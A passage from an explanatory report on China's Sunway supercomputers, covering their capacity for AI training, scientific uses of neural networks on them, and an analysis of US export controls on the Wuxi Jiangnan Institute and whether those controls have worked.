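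"Trained" here probably means that the software completed some training steps, which is enough to measure speed and show that the program works. The group does not appear to have released a finished model of this size or published test scores for one.

The amount of computation also makes a complete run unlikely. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. A dense model with 174 trillion parameters would need about 10^27 operations to train on a trillion tokens, which would take 33 years at one exaflops. If the router used 1 percent of the parameters for each token, the same run would take four months on nearly the whole machine. That is possible in principle, but it would be surprising for such a run to go unreported.

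*RedPajama* (2024) describes two finished language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, that its developers trained on the American supercomputer Summit. It gives the number of training tokens (800 billion and about a trillion), the settings the developers had to change because Summit's V100 chips lacked a convenient number format, and an evaluation against Meta's LLaMA models. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger model on the new Sunway system would take about 12 hours at one exaflops.

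No Sunway language model is known, probably because Chinese developers who wanted to build a language model had GPUs and standard software, and saw no reason to rewrite their programs for an unfamiliar chip. The machines' raw speed is not the reason. A military user could have trained a model in secret, but there is no published evidence of that.

Researchers have trained and tested much smaller networks on the machine. Each network represents the state of a grid of interacting quantum particles, and training adjusts the network until it gives the lowest possible energy. Li, Chen and colleagues used 106,529 parameters for a 24-by-24 grid in 2021. In *2^1296 Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) used 421,953 parameters for a 36-by-36 grid and reported state-of-the-art precision.

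The training run used nearly 40 million cores, or about 95 for every parameter. It needed this many because each adjustment to the network takes millions of samples and billions of passes through it. The method also uses a matrix that relates every parameter to every other. The problem requires double precision, at which the matrix would fill 1.4 terabytes. The run trained a neural network and produced a useful result, but it has more in common with traditional supercomputing than with building a chatbot.

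### Comparison with AI accelerators

The new-generation system's 102,400 chips have a combined peak of 5.66 exaflops in half precision. Nvidia rates the H100, its main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 989 teraflops in the same precision, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros. At these peak rates, it would take about 18 Sunway chips to match one H100 and about 5,700 H100s to match the whole machine.

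The machine probably matches fewer H100s in practice than it does at peak speed. BaGuaLu reached one exaflops, about 19 percent of the peak of the chips it used. If H100s ran at 40 percent of their peak, about 2,500 would match that speed.

The Sunway system has 9.8 petabytes (9,800 terabytes) of memory, about as much as 123,000 H100s with 80 GB each, though the Sunway memory is far slower. The system has the arithmetic performance of only a few thousand GPUs, but its memory capacity makes it very well suited to setting records for parameter counts.

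China's newer AI systems are much larger. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes the Sugon 8000, which can connect more than 100,000 Chinese accelerator cards. Wang and Ma do not give the system's speed, but 100,000 cards would match the Sunway system's peak if each reached only 57 teraflops in half precision, less than half the peak of a V100 from 2017. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have 17 times the Sunway system's peak.

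### AI inside scientific simulation, 2025–26

Recent AI work on Sunway machines mostly uses neural networks inside physical simulations to replace slow parts of the calculation. In the rocket-fuel simulation by Guo and colleagues (2025), one network estimates chemical reaction rates, and another estimates fluid properties such as density and temperature. The researchers had trained both networks beforehand, so the large run only applied them. That run reached 1.19 exaflops in mixed precision on 98,304 nodes, 22 percent of peak.

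Half precision made the matrix multiplications 4.2 times as fast, but it cut the total time for the networks by only 29 percent. Most of the remaining time was spent computing GELU, a smooth function that the networks apply between layers and that the chip computes slowly. Guo and colleagues replaced it with a table of precomputed values. After further tuning, the networks ran 6.9 times as fast as at the start. In the accuracy test, temperatures differed from those of the original program by 0.3 percent on average.

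*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates how the steel of a nuclear reactor vessel degrades over decades. Its neural network learns which atomic movements lead to lasting change, so the program wastes less time on atoms that hop back and forth. The researchers ran the program on four supercomputers, including the new-generation Sunway system, and it kept 92 to 97 percent of its efficiency as they added processors. The largest speedup over the conventional method, 452-fold, was on a single Nvidia A100. *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores* (Tom's Hardware) reports on another project, which uses a neural network on the Sunway system to model the quantum behavior of real molecules.

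TaihuLight is also still in use and hard to program. In *CodegenBench*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to write 20 common routines for it. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, produced correct code at the first attempt 48 percent of the time, and four of the nine never did. The same model scored 74 percent on a different set of standard routines for ordinary processors. The researchers blame much of the gap on a shortage of public documentation and example code. Newer models face the same shortage, though they may well do better.

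## The US restrictions and whether they work

The United States can restrict an export because of who is buying it, what the buyer will use it for, or what the item is. All three now apply to the Jiangnan Institute. BIS first restricted sales to named buyers, and in October 2022 it added rules on fast AI chips and on anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer. By then Sunway's engineers already had their exascale machine, so the effect of the later rules is hard to measure.

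### Named buyers

BIS has published the Entity List since February 1997, at first to warn exporters about buyers that might pass goods on to programs for weapons of mass destruction. It later widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. According to BIS's *Entity List*, if a buyer's entry covers "all items subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), an exporter needs a license even for items that could normally be sent to the buyer's country without one.

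In February 2015 BIS listed NUDT and the supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT's Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, was then the fastest computer in the world and ran on Intel processors. BIS told exporters that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards in Tianhe-2 and its predecessor, Tianhe-1A, and that officials believed both machines served "nuclear explosive activities" (quoted in BIS, 2022).

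The institute's listing in June 2019 was much vaguer than NUDT's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the institute's military owner and mission, but didn't name any American goods it had bought or calculations it had run. The terms were still just as strict. Exporters need a license for every item subject to the regulations, BIS presumes it will deny applications, and none of the usual exceptions apply. Getting off the list is also harder than getting on it, because the committee adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them.

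The same notice shows a weakness of lists. After 2015, NUDT kept buying goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, and from four addresses not on the list. BIS added the alias and the addresses more than four years after the original listing.

In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed seven more organizations: Sunway's partners in Shanghai, Chengdu and Wuxi; the supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou; and the chip designer Phytium. BIS wrote that all seven had procured American goods for activities supporting China's military, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction. The "and/or" makes it unclear whether BIS suspected the Wuxi center of nuclear weapons work or only of having military customers.

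### The supercomputer end-use rule

Since October 2022, exporters have had to consider the project as well as the buyer. They need a license for many kinds of chips, computers and components if they know the goods will help to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China, or will go into a part for one. This closes a gap in the Sunway case by covering NRCPC, which the 2019 and 2021 listings left out.

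BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or at least 200 in single precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters) or less. TaihuLight meets the speed threshold only in double precision, with a peak of 125.4 petaflops. Its chip is no faster in single precision, so it falls well short of 200. If BIS had used Linpack scores instead of theoretical peaks, TaihuLight's 93 petaflops would have missed the double-precision threshold too.

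TaihuLight almost certainly meets the space limit, although its developers did not publish its volume in these terms. The machine has 40 cabinets, so it fits if each takes up no more than 1,040 cubic feet. The cabinets alone are far smaller than that, though wide aisles and a high ceiling could bring the total close to the limit. However, 32 cabinets are enough to supply 100 petaflops, and those would fit at up to 1,300 cubic feet each.

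Unless BIS raises the 100-petaflop threshold, the definition covers ever smaller installations as chips improve. If the new-generation Sunway system also has 1,024 chips per cabinet, eight of its cabinets exceed the threshold. In LineShine, about 1,660 of the 45,360 chips would be enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) summarizes the latest changes to the regulations, which do not include a new definition.

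BIS expected the end-use rule to produce only five additional license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on chips and the computers containing them. One likely reason is that most of China's supercomputer builders were already on the Entity List. Exporters also had little reason to apply because BIS had announced that it would presume denial.

### Goods made outside the United States

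Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to US rules if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule can apply to a processor that a factory in Taiwan makes to a Chinese design, because the factory probably uses American machines or software. The ordinary rules would not apply if the chip contained no American parts and never passed through the United States.

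In October 2022 BIS applied a version of this rule to 28 organizations already on the Entity List, including the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The institute and 15 others came from the supercomputer listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021. The other 12 include universities and makers of surveillance software. BIS marks all 28 with "footnote 4" and has since given the same mark to other organizations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BIS 2025).

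BIS's reason was that many supercomputer parts that depend on American technology are made outside the United States, so conventional controls would not have cut off the American contribution. A parallel rule covers foreign-made goods for any Chinese supercomputer, whoever the buyer is.

### The law in December 2026

| Control | What it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's Entity List entry | Every item subject to US rules | In force since June 2019 |
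| Foreign direct product rule for footnote 4 bodies | Foreign-made goods that depend on US technology | In force since October 2022 |
| Supercomputer end-use rule | Chips, computers and components for a supercomputer | In force; now covers Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo |
| AI chip controls | Chips above set performance levels | In force; BIS eased its review of some applications in January 2026 |
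| Remote-access rule | AI chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Affiliates rule | Companies at least half owned by listed bodies | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

*Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology*, a compliance website's undated copy of the government record, shows the institute's entry as changed in October 2022. The entry still covers all items and now refers to the foreign direct product rule. It lists the same two aliases as in 2019, so it still does not include the 56th Research Institute, the reported owner.

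The affiliates rule would not fill that gap. The rule extends a listing down to companies that listed bodies own (BIS, 2025), but the 56th is above the institute. It would reach NRCPC only if listed bodies together owned at least half of it. BIS published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months to the suspension, so the rule will take effect in January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

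The January 2026 easing probably does not help the institute either. BIS began reviewing some chip exports case by case, but when several review policies apply to one application, it denies the application if any of them requires denial. The institute's Entity List entry still carries a presumption of denial.

The newest rule covers rented computing. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time over a network was outside the regulations. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide companies headquartered in China with computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

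### The case for denial

Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, described the purpose of the 2022 rules as keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. His colleague Thea Rozman Kendler said that China was using its supercomputing and AI capabilities to monitor its citizens and "fuel its military modernization". Both statements are in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Put as an argument, the case runs:

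1. China's supercomputers serve its military.
2. Their builders need inputs that the United States controls.
3. The substitutes are worse, or take longer to obtain.
4. Denying those inputs therefore costs China military capability.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold for the same machines. For Sunway, the second premise is the doubtful one.

### Military use

The evidence that the military was involved in the Sunway program is stronger than the evidence that any particular Sunway machine was used for military work. Around the end of 2012, Alspector, Brenner and colleagues wrote *China – A New Power in Supercomputing Hardware* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. The paper reported that defense money had largely paid for the ShenWei processors. It also listed possible military uses of an exascale computer, including designing nuclear weapons without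 tests and simulating combustion in jet engines.

In 2022, BIS went further and wrote that the "types of computing facilities" at listed bodies were used to design hypersonic missiles, stealth technology and nuclear weapons. The claim is about a type of facility, and BIS published no example of such work on a Sunway machine.

Nearly all the research published from these machines is civilian, such as work on drug discovery and climate models. A weapons laboratory also does not need the world's fastest computer for most of its work. It could do much of it on a machine below 100 petaflops built from ordinary server chips, which the supercomputer rule would not cover.

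The lack of published weapons work proves little, because no military would publish it. Alspector and colleagues thought that simulating combustion was beyond the machines of 2012 and required exascale. The rocket-fuel simulation by Guo and colleagues has since passed an exaflops, though only in mixed precision. Their paper is open science, but the same methods would interest anyone who designs missiles. The premise of the restrictions is therefore plausible, but this overlap also means that the restrictions affect a great deal of harmless research.

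### American inputs and the manufacture of Sunway chips

China's other supercomputer builders depended on American chips. Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 used Intel processors, and Sugon's affiliate Higon worked with AMD designs. Sunway BlueLight, which Alspector and colleagues credit to the institute and the server maker Inspur, already ran on Chinese processors in 2011. A ban on selling American processors to the institute would have come years after it stopped needing them.

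Supporters of the controls can reply that designing a processor is only part of producing one. Designers need specialized software, much of it American, and factories need American equipment. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers the software and the equipment if the chip is advanced and the factory is in China. The effect on Sunway depends on where its chips are made.

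Nobody has publicly confirmed who manufactures the Sunway chips. Alspector and colleagues list the SW1600, BlueLight's processor, as a 65-nanometer chip but do not name a factory. The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer. In Tom's Hardware's *Architecture of Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Proposed*, Anton Shilov guessed that the SW26010 was made on the 28-nanometer process of the Taiwanese company TSMC, based only on the year the chip appeared. He thought the Chinese manufacturer SMIC's 14-nanometer process would make sense for the successor, but he also considered TSMC possible.

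The legal consequences depend heavily on which of these guesses is correct. If TSMC made the chips, the foreign direct product rule would now let BIS block further orders. If SMIC made them at 14 nanometers, the relevant control would be the one on supplies to chip factories, which since October 2022 has covered Chinese plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers and below. An ordinary planar chip made at 28 nanometers falls outside that limit.

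Even if export controls succeed in limiting Chinese chip production, China might still be able to build a supercomputer, because one machine needs few wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. A standard wafer holds about 110 chips of 500 square millimeters, roughly the size of the SW26010. If the SW26010-Pro is similar in size and half the chips fail, the 107,520 in the new-generation system would take about 2,000 wafers. That is a small order for a large factory, and a government that cares about the machine can give it priority. A shortage would affect companies that want millions of AI chips much more.

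So the premise fails for American processors and may hold for design software and manufacturing. Outsiders cannot settle it without knowing the factory.

### Substitutes and delay

Sunway's domestic chips had slow memory and required users to rewrite code. The lack of American parts can explain these problems only partly, because the designers chose to devote chip area to arithmetic. The early hardware still compared well with Intel's in energy efficiency. According to Alspector and colleagues, the SW1600 delivered 2 gigaflops per watt, slightly more than Intel's Sandy Bridge, although Intel was using a newer manufacturing process. Nvidia's best accelerator chip reached 5.9 gigaflops per watt.

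The clearest case of delay is in Shenzhen, where LineShine arrived four years late and without the AMD-derived chip originally planned. The 2019 listing of AMD's Chinese partner may not have caused the whole delay, since large computers often run late, but Kahaner had predicted such a delay in 2021.

LineShine is also the best evidence against the controls. BIS listed the Shenzhen center in 2021 and put it under the foreign direct product rule in 2022, and the center now has the fastest computer on the TOP500. A defender can correctly answer that measuring what China lost means comparing its machines with the ones it would have built, and built earlier, if its engineers could have bought whatever they liked. But that claim is hard to test, because almost any Chinese success is compatible with an even greater one that never happened. The delay in Shenzhen is more persuasive because the result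 can be compared with a plan that had a date.

### Did American curbs create Sunway?

Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, gives the official Chinese view. It argues that Chinese engineers reinvented the architecture once foreign chips became unreliable, and that sanctions became "a catalyst for innovation". It begins its account with the 2015 action over Tianhe-2.

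The dates do not support a similar claim that some accounts make about TaihuLight, which appeared 16 months after that action. The first ShenWei chip dates from 2006 and BlueLight from 2011. Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper on the four-core-group architecture, with performance figures for a prototype, in October 2014, four months before the listing. More than two years before the listing, Alspector and colleagues had described China's stated policy of reducing its dependence on foreign technology. The 2015 action cannot have caused the turn to domestic chips, though it may have brought Sunway more money or prestige.

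The Chinese view fits LineShine better. Shenzhen had intended to use a design derived from AMD's, and used a Chinese processor instead after the United States blocked that option. The same episode also supports the American case, since the change seems to have delayed Shenzhen by years. Whether the United States benefited overall depends on how much that delay mattered compared with what it lost. China's builders now need American suppliers less, so Washington has less to withhold from them in future.

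The two governments also judge the controls by different standards. Xinhua judges them by whether they stopped China, which they did not. BIS wrote in 2022 that it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and develop supercomputers for purposes contrary to American interests. Delaying China and raising its costs would meet that aim.

So far there is little sign that the restrictions have even delayed the institute. It had been on the Entity List for less than two years when its program's exascale machine reportedly began running in March 2021. The US listed the institute's partners a month later and introduced the broader rules the following year. A successor to that machine would be the first real test of these later measures. None has publicly appeared, but Sunway's major systems came out in 2011, 2016 and 2021, so the next would only now be due.
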